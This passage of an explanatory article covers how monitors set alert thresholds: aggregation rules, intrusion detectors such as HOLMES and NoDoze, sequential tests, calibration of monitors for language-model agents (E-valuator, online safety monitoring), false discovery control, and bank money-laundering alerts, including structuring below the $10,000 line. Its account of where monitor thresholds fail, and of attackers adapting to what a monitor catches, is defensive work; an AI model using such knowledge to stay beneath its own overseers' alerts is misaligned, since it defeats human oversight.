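After fixing each model's threshold, Lim and colleagues gradually added ordinary transactions to the benign accounts, from 1 up to 128 and finally the full history. The two maximum-based models' false-positive rates per account stayed low and did not rise steadily, as they would have if every transaction had been a new chance of a false alert. The averaging models were unstable, and their scores could shift considerably when a fuller history replaced a small part of it.

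Averaging also lost evidence when the added transactions went into illicit accounts. On one synthetic set with full histories, averaging after processing reached an average precision (a summary of precision over all levels of recall) of 0.137, compared with 0.467 for TRACK and 0.482 for the plain maximum. On another synthetic set, however, the plain maximum reached only 0.529, while TRACK reached 0.929.

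These results are consistent with the idea that more transactions create more chances for a false alarm. The plain maximum of an account's transaction scores cannot fall when transactions are added, so its false-positive rate can only have stayed level or risen a little. Any rise was small probably because an account's ordinary transactions resemble each other, so later ones add little chance of a higher score. Three of the five datasets also had few transactions to combine, with the median account having between two and six in the period examined. The other two datasets, with medians of 189 and 216, are both synthetic.

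The labels are a more serious limitation. Lim and colleagues labelled an account positive if at least one of its transactions was positive, which suits rules based on a maximum. They acknowledge that a real case may depend on a combination of transfers. Their test therefore supports selective pooling when a few actions are suspicious in themselves, but it does not show how well such pooling detects harm that exists only in the combination of actions.

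### Distinct steps and chains of events

A union rule counts each distinct component once, however often it occurs:

U = Σ<sub>c∈C</sub> w<sub>c</sub>,

where C is the set of components found anywhere in the trace, such as the stages of an attack, and w<sub>c</sub> is the weight of each. Repetition adds nothing, which can make a large difference. On a cloud server that Xiao and colleagues examined after a real attack, one detector wrongly flagged 39,817 items in the graph, but these belonged to only 321 distinct programs, files or connections.

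A union rule can flag benign users because they also collect components over time. Suppose an alert requires four of seven components, and each component appears independently by chance in 5% of benign sessions. About 0.02% of benign sessions would trigger the alert. If the monitor pooled 20 sessions from the same account, each component would have a 64% chance of appearing at least once, and 79% of benign accounts would trigger the alert. A union rule therefore needs some limit on which actions it may pool.

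HOLMES, an intrusion detector from 2018, uses causal links as that limit. Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues (2018), in *HOLMES*, designed it for long attacks by skilled groups, which typically pass through seven stages, from the first break-in to the removal of traces. HOLMES matches events in a computer's logs to known attack techniques. It then connects them only if information could have flowed from one to the next, for example because a compromised program started the second process. In each stage only the most severe technique counts, with a value S<sub>i</sub> of 2, 6, 8 or 10, or 1 if the stage is missing. The score of the whole chain is

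S<sub>1</sub><sup>w<sub>1</sub></sup> × S<sub>2</sub><sup>w<sub>2</sub></sup> × … × S<sub>7</sub><sup>w<sub>7</sub></sup>,

with weights rising from 1.1 for the first stage to 1.7 for the last. Taking logarithms turns this product into a weighted sum over distinct stages. The severities come from a general rating scale for software vulnerabilities, however, so the result is not a measure of evidence in nats. Milajerdi and colleagues chose the product because it separated attacks from benign activity better than several kinds of sum on their training data.

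The HOLMES team tested its system on nine staged attacks against seven computers, with 20 days of logs. The attacks scored between 608 and 4,649,220, while the highest benign score was 338. Any threshold between 338 and 608 would have perfectly separated the attacks from benign activity, but that gap is narrow, and it rests on only nine attacks and the same data used to set the threshold. For a two-week live trial, which added attacks that move between computers, the team adjusted the threshold to 1,378. That threshold would have missed the unfinished attack that had scored 608.

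HOLMES missed no attacks in the live trial but raised some false alarms, whose number Milajerdi and colleagues do not give. The false alarms came from administrators logging in remotely from addresses HOLMES treated as untrusted. It combined everything they did in those sessions into one score. This is another case of clustered benign flags, because one wrong assumption about the login made all the later commands look suspicious. Another two weeks of only benign activity produced no false alarms. At 95% confidence, that is still compatible with one false alarm every five days on that simulated network (arithmetic).

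NoDoze (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) re-examines alerts from an existing detector. In a staged ransomware attack, that detector raised one alert when malware connected to other machines and another when a technician's diagnostic tool did the same. The two events looked alike but had different histories. NoDoze follows the chain of events before and after each alert and estimates how regular each event is from how often it has happened in the organisation. It multiplies these regularities along the chain and subtracts the product from 1 to obtain an anomaly score.

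This formula has the exposure problem too. Since no regularity exceeds 1, adding an event can raise the anomaly score but never lower it. A chain of five events with a regularity of 0.9 each scores 0.41, and a chain of twenty scores 0.88 (calculated from the formula). Hassan and colleagues added a correction factor, which they estimate from how the scores of known false alerts change with chain length.

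The NoDoze paper reports a test on 364 alerts raised over five days at a research company, 50 of them from simulated attacks and malware. It estimates that a suitable threshold would remove 84% of the false alarms, leaving a false-positive rate of 16% per benign alert. If the filter kept all 50 true alerts, precision would rise from 14% to about 50%. However, the simulations made true alerts unusually common. On the day of the ransomware exercise, only one of more than 100 alerts concerned the attack. At that proportion, the same filter's precision would be only about 6% (the 50% and 6% figures are calculated).

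A product of regularities is also only half of a likelihood ratio, because it measures how rare a chain is among benign users but not how common it is among attackers. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) argues that rankings based on frequency, including NoDoze's, cope badly with attackers who use ordinary system commands. Hassan and colleagues had from the start excluded attacks made up entirely of normal events. NoDoze was also slow when Carbon Filter's developers ran it for comparison. *Carbon Filter* (2024) reports that it took about 10 seconds per alert, over 5,000 times as long as their own system.

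More recent evaluations of later detectors in the same family give some reason to doubt the clean separation that HOLMES achieved. HOLMES's test data came from a DARPA programme in which the benign activity was fairly simple. Xiao and colleagues found that in one widely used dataset from that programme, over 96% of processes had previously unseen kinds of entries in less than a fifth of their logs. On a real computer this was true of only about 65% of processes, and for about 20% every entry was of a new kind. Orthrus, one of the five detectors they tested, kept its false-positive rate below 1% on the computer with changing activity, but it flagged only 9 of 31,729 malicious items in the attack on the cloud server.

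Some published precision figures also depend on which alarms in a graph researchers count as correct. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, found that several systems reveal an attack without showing investigators enough of the processes involved. Moon and colleagues examined 994 alarms from the detector ThreaTrace. Its precision was 94% under its own scoring method, which counts an alarm as correct if it falls within two steps of a known malicious item. Only seven of the 994 alarms flagged an item that ThreaTrace's own labels mark as malicious, a precision of 0.7% per alarm.

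## How to set a threshold when scores are checked again and again

A developer who scores finished traces compares each trace's score with the threshold once. A live monitor compares them after every action, because an alert is most useful while the attack is still going on. A threshold that suits a single comparison is too low for a live monitor, since a benign trace triggers an alert if its score crosses the threshold at any point, even if the score later falls back.

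Suppose the scores of benign actions are pure noise and the monitor applies a conventional two-sided significance test at the 5% level to their running average. Testing once, at the end of each trace, gives a false positive in 5% of traces. Testing after every action raises that rate to about 19% for traces of 10 actions, 37% for 100 and 53% for 1,000 (calculated), and it approaches 100% as traces get longer.

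Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms when monitoring a language model that grades other models' answers. A common way to check whether such a judge has changed is to compare its recent scores with human ones, repeating a test at the 5% significance level whenever a new score arrives. Li ran this check on 60 streams from each of two datasets, with up to 240 tests per stream (calculated). The judge never changed, but the check raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in one dataset and 67% in the other. An e-process, a method designed for repeated checking, raised a false alarm on about 3% of streams in the first dataset.

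The simplest remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate equally among the checks. To keep the false-positive rate of a 1,000-action trace at 1%, each check may wrongly flag only 0.001% of benign traces. This is stricter than necessary when successive scores are nearly identical, and the developer has to know the maximum trace length in advance. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies models that generate images in steps, also describes calibrating the threshold on the maximum score over the whole sequence. That approach is less strict when scores are correlated, and E-valuator, discussed below, uses a version of it for agents.

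### Wald's test and the CUSUM chart

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for factory inspection. It keeps the log-likelihood sum described earlier as a running total, Λ<sub>n</sub>, which starts at zero and gains one term with each action.

The test has two thresholds. For a false-positive rate α and a miss rate β (one minus recall), it raises an alert when Λ<sub>n</sub> reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and clears the trace when Λ<sub>n</sub> falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). Between the two thresholds, it continues to the next action. For 90% recall and the false-positive rate of 0.009% per account calculated earlier, the thresholds are +9.2 and −2.3 nats. If actions are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer actions on average.

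Wald's test suits a trace that is harmful throughout or benign throughout. But someone may use an account honestly for months before a thief takes it over, and by then the test has already cleared the account. Removing the lower threshold does not help much. If the honest months have brought the sum down to −50 nats, the thief's actions can add 59 nats of evidence before an alert fires.

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control, solves this by never letting the sum fall below zero:

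W<sub>n</sub> = max( 0, W<sub>n−1</sub> + ln [ P(a<sub>n</sub> | harmful) / P(a<sub>n</sub> | benign) ] ).

An alert fires when W<sub>n</sub> exceeds a threshold b. A chart that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alert on every benign account, so its lifetime false-positive rate is 100%. Statisticians instead measure false alarms by the average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives a lower bound of e<sup>b</sup> for the average run length. A threshold of ln γ therefore guarantees an average of at least γ actions before the first false alert.

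For the account in the first section, with 20 sessions of 50 actions a month, a false-positive rate of 0.009% per account-month corresponds to an average run length of about 11.1 million actions, so the threshold is 16.2 nats. The average delay before a true alert is roughly the threshold divided by the average evidence per harmful action. At 0.05 nats per action, the alert comes about 320 actions after the attack begins, compared with 184 for Wald's threshold of 9.2 nats. The extra delay comes from not knowing when an attack might start. Reducing false alerts further adds fairly little delay, because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the run length. Cutting them by another factor of ten raises the threshold by 2.3 nats, which adds 46 harmful actions to the delay (all calculated).

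The bound is conservative, and Halme and Koivunen note that developers can find a more exact threshold by simulation. But when the average run length is counted in actions, heavy users get more false alerts. An account with 10,000 actions a month is about ten times as likely to trigger a false alert that month as an account with 1,000.

### Betting that an account is harmful

An e-process limits the probability that a benign trace ever triggers an alert, however long the trace becomes. It is easiest to understand as a series of bets. The monitor starts with an imaginary dollar. Before each action, it bets this money that the account is harmful, at odds that are fair if the account is benign.

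Suppose network scans make up 10% of benign actions and 20% of harmful ones. If the next action is a scan, the monitor's money doubles (20% ÷ 10%). If it is anything else, the money shrinks to about 0.89 of its value (80% ÷ 90%). On a benign account, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 ≈ 1, so the monitor gains nothing on average. On a harmful account, the money tends to grow.

Now suppose that the money had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching $100 on a benign account. A gambler could stop as soon as it did and would have more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game that starts with $1. The chance is therefore at most 1%. In general, if M<sub>t</sub> is the money after t actions,

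P( M<sub>t</sub> ≥ 1/α for some t | benign ) ≤ α.

An e-process is a non-negative running score whose average on benign traces is at most 1, no matter when one stops. The product of the actions' likelihood ratios is an e-process, and its logarithm is the sum Λ<sub>n</sub>. By Ville's inequality, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α on a benign trace is at most α, however long the trace is. For a false-positive rate of 0.009%, the threshold 1/α is about 11,100, or 9.3 nats, barely above Wald's threshold.

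The money can shrink to almost nothing during a long benign period, so this e-process is also slow to detect a late attack. A developer can restart it with a new dollar each session, but the limit then applies to each session rather than to the whole account.

The guarantee also depends on the bets being fair. If benign users run scans in bursts, so that half of all scans are followed by another, a monitor that assumes 10% gains 44% on average after each benign scan (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.89). Ville's inequality no longer holds, and long benign traces can trigger alerts far too often. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) argues more generally that a model learned from data is never exactly right, so a test of whether it fits should almost certainly raise an alarm. It proposes testing a set of plausible models and raising the alarm only if the true one appears to lie outside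 the set. A monitor for misuse could include many kinds of benign user in the set, though this would presumably also make some attacks harder to distinguish from benign use.

There is little direct evidence on agents. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replayed recorded tool use from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, through two likelihood-ratio monitors with a permitted false-positive rate of 5% per stream. Neither monitor raised a false alarm on 48 unattacked streams. But each stream had only four episodes, and the simpler monitor, as configured, needs at least two violations to raise an alarm. If 5% of clean episodes contain a violation, which is the rate set in that monitor, only about 1.4% of four-episode streams would contain two or more, so fewer than one false alarm would be expected in 48 streams. The result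 is therefore almost no evidence about false-positive rates on long traces.

### E-valuator and the single threshold

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) calibrates the threshold on real traces, so it does not rely on exact probabilities. The method is meant to stop agents that are heading for a wrong answer, so a "benign" trace in this case is one that ends in a correct answer. A verifier, usually another language model, scores the trace after each step.

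E-valuator divides the labelled traces into two halves. On one half it trains a simple classifier for each step t, which takes all the scores so far and estimates the probability g<sub>t</sub> that the trace will succeed. If s is the share of successful traces, Bayes' rule turns this estimate into a density ratio:

M<sub>t</sub> = (1 − g<sub>t</sub>) / g<sub>t</sub> × s / (1 − s).

The density ratio is the likelihood ratio of the whole sequence of scores, so the method does not require steps to be independent.

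The other half of the traces sets the threshold. For each successful trace, E-valuator records the highest M<sub>t</sub> at any step, because an alert fires if any step crosses the threshold. It then sorts these n maxima and uses the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is the smallest number for which

P( Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k ) ≤ δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration sample then yields a threshold whose false-positive rate per trace is at most α. For 100 successful traces, α = 10% and δ = 5%, the threshold is the 96th-lowest score (k = 96, calculated). Four calibration traces score above it, rather than the ten that α alone would allow, and this margin protects against a sample whose scores happen to be unusually low.

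Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics problems and questions. On HotpotQA, a question-answering set, they allowed false alerts on up to 40% of successful traces. E-valuator caught 78% of failing traces and wrongly flagged 31% of successful ones. The same calibration applied to the verifier's raw scores caught only 36% and wrongly flagged 12%. The density ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold, and without that calibration, caught 84% of failing traces but wrongly flagged 41% of successful ones, probably because the estimated ratios were inexact.

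Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found that a simpler method often does about as well. It raises an alert the first time the verifier's raw safety score falls below one fixed threshold, the same for every step. One way to choose the threshold is conformal risk control. If F of the n benign calibration traces would trigger an alert, the developer picks the most sensitive threshold for which

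(F + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

This keeps the false-positive rate at or below ε on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version uses a confidence bound and, like E-valuator, guarantees this limit for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets.

On mathematics problems, the single threshold had recall similar to that of E-valuator's calibrated version and typically flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, considerably earlier than E-valuator did. E-valuator had higher recall on conversations where testers tried to get harmful replies from a model, but the single threshold did better on FineHarm, another set of harmful exchanges. A version of E-valuator with the fixed threshold 1/α exceeded its permitted false-positive rate on one model's solutions when that rate was set at 5% and at 10%.

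The comparison of speed is less clear than it looks because Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the failures that each monitor catches, so a monitor that also catches some difficult cases late will seem slower. Still, their results are hard to reconcile with the single threshold's poor performance in the E-valuator tests. The most likely explanation is that the verifiers differed. Both groups used the MATH problem set, for instance, but scored the steps with different models. A density ratio can extract more information from a score whose meaning changes from step to step, but it adds little to a score that already separates good traces from bad.

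Neither study tests rare misuse by agents. Some agents in the E-valuator tests use tools, but their failures are wrong answers. In the mathematics tests by Schirmer and colleagues, between 10% and 74% of solutions were wrong. Schirmer and colleagues list permitted false-positive rates from 5% to 50% of benign sequences. Even the lowest is more than 500 times the 0.009% that a monitor for rare harm may need.

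### How many benign traces calibration takes

E-valuator cannot set a finite threshold unless the number of benign calibration traces satisfies

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

The most cautious threshold is the highest score in the calibration set. Even that may be too low if all n scores fall in the lower 1 − α of the benign distribution, which happens with probability (1 − α)<sup>n</sup>. The condition keeps this probability at or below δ. At 95% confidence, it is nearly the same as the 3/n rule given earlier for testing a monitor, so certifying a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 benign traces. The table gives the minimum number of benign traces for several rates, calculated from the two formulas, for this method and for conformal risk control, whose guarantee holds only on average.

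| Permitted false-positive rate per trace | Benign traces, 95% confidence | Benign traces, guarantee on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9,999 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99,999 |

In practice, a developer needs more traces than this. E-valuator needs an equal number of additional traces, including harmful ones, to learn the density ratios. The 95% confidence also leaves a 5% chance that the threshold is too low. A developer who wants an overall false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, including that chance, and splits it as Sadhuka and colleagues do in their experiments (nine-tenths for α and one-tenth for δ) needs about 128,000 benign traces for the threshold alone (arithmetic). The traces must also be independent. If 30,000 traces come from 1,500 accounts, they contain less information than 30,000 independent traces would, and a guarantee per account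 requires 30,000 accounts.

Wrong labels do even more damage. If a developer assumes that 30,000 unreviewed traces are all benign when three of them are harmful, the threshold will be at least as high as the highest score among those three. A new harmful trace has only a one-in-four chance of scoring above all three, so recall falls to 25% or less (arithmetic). The developer can fix this by reviewing only the highest-scoring calibration traces by hand, because the others don't affect the threshold.

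Conformal risk control can guarantee recall instead, and a loose guarantee takes little data. Nine harmful traces are enough to guarantee 90% recall on average, because 1/(9 + 1) is 10%. This holds only if the nine traces are representative of future attacks, and an attacker who knows what the monitor catches will use different attacks.

### When traffic changes

All these guarantees depend on new benign traces resembling the calibration set. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists three things that commonly change after an agent is deployed: its memory and the documents it retrieves, the versions and formats of its tools, and its environment or workload. A software update that makes every coding agent run an unfamiliar command could raise the scores of thousands of benign traces on the same day.

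Strict thresholds are especially sensitive to such shifts. If benign scores are normally distributed and rise by half a standard deviation, a threshold calibrated for a false-positive rate of 1% per trace will produce 3.4%, and one calibrated for 0.01% will produce 0.064%, more than six times the intended rate. If scores rise by a full standard deviation, the stricter threshold will produce 33 times its intended rate (calculated).

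The scoring model, or judge, can change too. When Li switched to a different version of the judge model, average scores rose by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter scoring prompt lowered them by up to 0.23. To detect such changes, Li has the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of human-labeled items. Since the items never change, a shift in their scores can only come from the judge. With 200 items, the method detected the version change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other, typically about 500 items after the change. A misuse monitor could re-score old benign traces in the same way, but this would not detect a change in what users do. To account for that, the developer has to collect and review new traces and calibrate again.

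### Many accounts at once

Limiting the false-alert rate for each account still allows many false alerts across a service. At a rate of 0.009%, a million benign accounts would produce 90 false alerts on average, whether or not the accounts behave independently. A company could apply a Bonferroni correction across accounts to keep the chance of any false alert among the million to at most 5%, but with an e-process, each account would then need a score of 20 million (1 million / 0.05), or 16.8 nats, to trigger an alert.

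A less strict aim is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alerts that are false (counted as zero when there are no alerts). The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, starts with a p-value for each account, which is the probability that a benign account would score at least as high. It ranks the N accounts from smallest p-value to largest and finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k × d / N, where d is the chosen limit on the false discovery rate. It then flags the first k accounts.

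Here is an invented example with ten accounts and d = 10%. The other six accounts have p-values above 0.31.

| Rank | p-value | Limit (rank × 10% ÷ 10) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.02 | No |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.04 | No |

The largest rank within its limit is 3, so the procedure flags the first three accounts, including the one at rank 2 that exceeded its own limit. A Bonferroni correction at the same level would apply a limit of 0.01 to every account and flag only the first. The procedure's limits loosen as more accounts look suspicious, which works well when true cases are common.

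When harmful accounts are very rare, the limits stay strict. Suppose the hypothetical monitor that catches 90% of harmful accounts at a false-positive rate of 1% has normally distributed scores. Among a million accounts, 100 of them harmful, the procedure with d = 10% would flag about 16 accounts on average and catch only about 15 of the 100. With ten harmful accounts, it would flag no accounts at all about half the time (both calculated). It flags so few because the evidence is too weak to identify more while keeping nine out of ten alerts correct, not because the procedure is defective.

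A calibration set that is too small can prevent nearly all alerts. With 30,000 benign accounts in the set, the smallest p-value that a developer can establish without further assumptions is 1 in 30,001. For a million accounts and d = 10%, the procedure would flag none unless at least 334 of them had that p-value. Even if all 100 harmful accounts scored above every calibration account, only about 33 benign ones would normally do so too, for a total of about 133, so the procedure would almost never raise an alert (arithmetic).

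*Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (2013) adapts the procedure to repeated checks of many data streams by giving each stream a running test statistic instead of a single p-value. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that no such adaptation can control the false discovery rate for charts like CUSUM if the user may stop at any time. Even if no account is harmful, a chart with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alert. If the user stops at that moment, every alert in the report is false, so the worst-case false discovery rate is 100%, however long the wait. Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting the error divided by the expected monitoring time instead. A company that accepts a false discovery rate of 10% over 30 daily checks would set this limit at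 0.33% per day (10% / 30).

Their procedures combine CUSUM-like scores with a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values, which are the values of an e-process when it is stopped. With ordinary e-values, this version flags k of N accounts if each has an e-value of at least N/(k × d), and it remains valid when accounts depend on each other, as they do when one software update affects thousands of them. For a million accounts and d = 10%, a single alert needs an e-value of 10 million, or 16.1 nats, while 100 simultaneous alerts need 100,000 each, or 11.5 nats (arithmetic).

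A precision of about 1% can be enough for alerts that only lead to a review, so a company could set d at 99% for them. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would then flag almost 9,000 of the million accounts in the first example, 89 of them harmful (calculated). With that many flags, the company would probably have to set the threshold by its alert budget rather than by the false discovery rate.

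## How banks set thresholds for money-laundering alerts

For decades, banks have set thresholds to limit alerts to the number they can review, and most of their alerts are false too. Some customers also try to stay below the threshold. The best-known method is structuring, or "smurfing", which means splitting a large sum into payments small enough to avoid attention.

### The $10,000 line

A US law of 1970 requires banks to report every cash transaction of more than $10,000, whether or not it looks suspicious. By the mid-1980s, criminals were responding to this public threshold by splitting their deposits to avoid the reports, a practice called structuring (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025, *Searching for Smurfs*). Congress outlawed structuring in 1986.

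In the United States, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* of the Code of Federal Regulations also requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank totals deposits and withdrawals separately and includes transactions from all its domestic branches. In this very simple aggregation rule, the entity is a person, the window is one business day and the score is the sum of the transactions.

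Three deposits of $9,000 at three branches on a Monday therefore lead to a report, but the same deposits on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday do not. Deposits on separate days can still be illegal structuring, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as cash transactions in any amount, on one or more days and at one or more institutions, made to evade the reports. But a bank's records don't show a customer's purpose, so the three entries look the same whether a restaurant is depositing its daily takings or a drug dealer is splitting $27,000.

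The sum also includes only transactions that the bank knows are connected. Someone who spreads deposits over five companies or five helpers may look like five unrelated customers. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, has issued guidance on people who own several companies, each with its own tax number and accounts.

FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), published jointly with four other regulators, covers cash transactions close to $10,000. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains that a bank need not file a suspicious activity report merely because transactions are near that amount, but must file if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. The bank's monitoring should still look for sums split across days or institutions.

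The $10,000 reporting threshold has not changed, though there are proposals to raise it. A Senate bill of October 2025 would raise it to $30,000, according to Mondaq's *The "Streamline Act" Seeks To Raise Reporting Thresholds*. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that his department was working on higher thresholds that depend on how long a bank has known its customer, as PYMNTS reported in *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* describes an order with a lower threshold near the Mexican border, where currency exchangers, cheque cashers and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions from $1,000. The border order sets a different threshold for a particular group, as Treasury's plan would, and banks' own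 alert systems already work this way.

### From scenario to report

Banks set their own thresholds for money-laundering alerts and keep them confidential. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) describes the usual process, in which software raises an alert and a bank officer reviews it, then either dismisses it or reports the matter to the national authority. Since it is often hard to tell whether a single transaction is money laundering, the software may examine all of a customer's activity on one account or across all their accounts.

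Most of this software applies rules written by experts, which banks call scenarios. An invented scenario for structuring might raise an alert when, within ten business days, a customer makes

N ≥ 4 cash deposits of less than $10,000 each, with a total S ≥ θ<sub>g</sub>.

The subscript g stands for the customer's segment, a group of customers who normally behave alike. The threshold might be $15,000 for students and $120,000 for large restaurants. A single threshold low enough to flag a student with $20,000 in cash would also fill the review queue with restaurants.

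A bank can define customer segments by hand, for example by line of business, or let an algorithm find them. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study by Larik and Haider, who used about 8.2 million transactions to sort clients into clusters and then compared each new transaction with the sizes and frequencies typical of its cluster. Larik and Haider had no labels showing which transactions were suspicious, so they could say little about how many of their alerts were correct. Criminals can also exploit segments, because a launderer who opens an account as a restaurant gets the threshold set for restaurants.

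The ten-day window normally moves forward every day, so the scenario checks each customer about 250 times a year. Consecutive windows share nine of their ten days, so one burst of deposits can cross the threshold several days in a row. A bank that counted each crossing as a new alert would record many more alerts than one that merged them into a single case.

Review usually has at least two stages. A first reviewer compares the activity with what the bank knows about the customer and closes the alert if there is an ordinary explanation. Otherwise the alert goes to an investigator, who looks at the customer's wider history and decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. If 300 alerts lead to 60 investigations and 15 reports, 20% of alerts were escalated and 5% were reported. Banks use "yield" to mean either figure.

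### How banks tune a threshold

A new scenario has no record of past alerts, so banks often start from a percentile. Suppose a bank has 20,000 small retailers as customers and adds up the cash deposits that the scenario counts for each one over a ten-day window. If the bank sets the threshold at the 98.5th percentile, say $50,000, the scenario flags 300 retailers. The percentile determines the number of alerts, so the scenario would flag 300 retailers even if none of them had laundered money.

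The bank then tests the threshold from both sides. In above-the-line testing, it groups the alerts into score bands and calculates the yield of each band. In below-the-line testing, its staff review a sample of customers who scored just under the threshold. The counts below are invented, and the yields are calculated from them.

| Cash deposits in the window | Customers | Reviewed | Reports | Yield |
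|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 to $50,000 (no alert) | 400 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| $50,000 to $60,000 | 160 | 160 | 2 | 1.3% |
| $60,000 to $80,000 | 90 | 90 | 4 | 4.4% |
| Over $80,000 | 50 | 50 | 9 | 18% |

Raising the threshold to $60,000 would eliminate 160 reviews, more than half of the total, and lose two of the 15 reports. The yield would rise from 5% to 9.3%. Lowering the threshold to $40,000 would add 400 reviews and perhaps four reports. The estimate of four reports is very uncertain, because finding one suspicious customer in a sample of 100 is consistent with anywhere from 1 to 19 in the whole band at 95% confidence.

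The bank should weigh the cost of reviewing the weakest alerts against their yield, here 1.3%. It should also look at what the two reports near the threshold were about, because a report on a greengrocer evading tax adds as much to the yield as one on a trafficking ring.

The sample from below the threshold is only useful if staff review it as carefully as real alerts. Mixing these cases into the normal queue would be sensible, since a reviewer who knows that a case scored too low to raise an alert may expect to find nothing. If a review gives the bank reason to suspect a customer, the bank may be legally required to file a report even though the software raised no alert.

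Below-the-line testing can show a bank whether to move the line a little, but it does not measure recall, because sampling near the line gives almost no information about launderers who stay far below it. In the example, 19,300 retailers deposited less than $40,000, and nobody reviewed any of them. If one in 1,000 of these deserved a report, there would be about 19 such customers, as many as the bank found or estimated in all four bands of the table. Even a random sample of 300 of these retailers with no suspicious cases would only rule out a rate above about 1%, or 193 customers.

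Banks also have to defend their thresholds to supervisors. They normally record the data, the percentile, the samples and the reasons for each change, so that someone who wasn't involved can repeat the analysis. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed requirements that would include independent testing against objective criteria and direct more resources toward higher-risk customers, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. FinCEN also acknowledges that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. This should make it easier to defend a change that gives up two reports to save 160 reviews, if the bank can show the counts.

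FinCEN encourages banks to document decisions not to file a report but does not require it, according to an article on Mondaq. A bank that stopped recording why it closed alerts would save time but lose the best evidence for the next tuning of its thresholds.

### Where the 90% to 98% figures come from

Articles on money laundering often state that 90%, 95% or 98% of alerts are false positives, mostly repeating figures from earlier publications. Jensen and Iosifidis write that over 98% "can be" false, citing another work. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) gives a range of 90–95%, also from earlier literature. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Naser Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021) quotes 95–98% from a 2021 report by Lannoo and Parlour for CEPS, a European think tank.

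Naser Eddin and colleagues also provide a first-hand figure. In about a year of alerts from one unnamed bank, over 97% of the alerted accounts were false alarms. This agrees well with the second-hand numbers, but it comes from only one bank, which may not be typical, as a client or partner of Feedzai, the fraud-detection company where most of the team worked.

These figures are all shares of alerts, not false-positive rates. In the retailer example, 95% of alerts were false, but only about 1.4% of benign customers (285 of nearly 20,000) had an alert in that window.

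An alert normally counts as true if the bank filed a suspicious activity report, but no court has tested the suspicion in that report. Some reported customers are innocent, and the bank has probably dismissed alerts about some guilty ones. The 2025 guidance shows how much measured precision can depend on filing policy. If a bank used to report every series of deposits near $10,000 and now reports only those with signs of evasion, the measured precision of its structuring scenario will fall, even though the scenario and the customers haven't changed.

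Naser Eddin and colleagues used even looser labels. The bank labelled each transfer by whether it was part of a report, and the researchers then marked every account involved in a reported transfer as suspicious on that day. An alert on an honest shop that received money from a suspected launderer would therefore count as a true positive.

The share of reports that help an investigation would be a better measure, but banks rarely learn it because the authorities generally give them little feedback. FinCEN (2025) quotes a Treasury official who wants to "de-prioritize low-value activity", which suggests that many reports are of little use but gives no figure. Counting only useful reports could greatly reduce precision. If, hypothetically, investigators used one report in ten, a scenario with a 5% yield would produce one useful report for every 200 alerts.

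### Sorting alerts with machine learning

A bank can keep its scenarios unchanged and have a second model score the alerts they produce. Naser Eddin and colleagues call this a triage model. The bank either closes low-scoring alerts without review or moves them to the back of the queue. Because the scenarios still generate every alert, the bank can explain to a supervisor why each one arose.

The team had about half a million alerted transfers between 400,000 accounts. They trained on the first 60% of the period, used the next 10% to choose among 50 models, and tested on the last 30%. Splitting by date is stricter than splitting at random because it tests the model on customers' later behaviour.

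For each account, the model received about 100 summaries of money sent and received, over windows of between one day and two months. This version caught close to 80% of suspicious accounts (its recall) while keeping 20% of the false alerts. Adding the number of counterparties of each account and of its direct contacts raised recall by 11.6 percentage points. Other features measured how quickly random walks through the network of transfers reach an account that the bank has already reported. With both additions, recall was about 95%, 15.5 points higher than in the first version.

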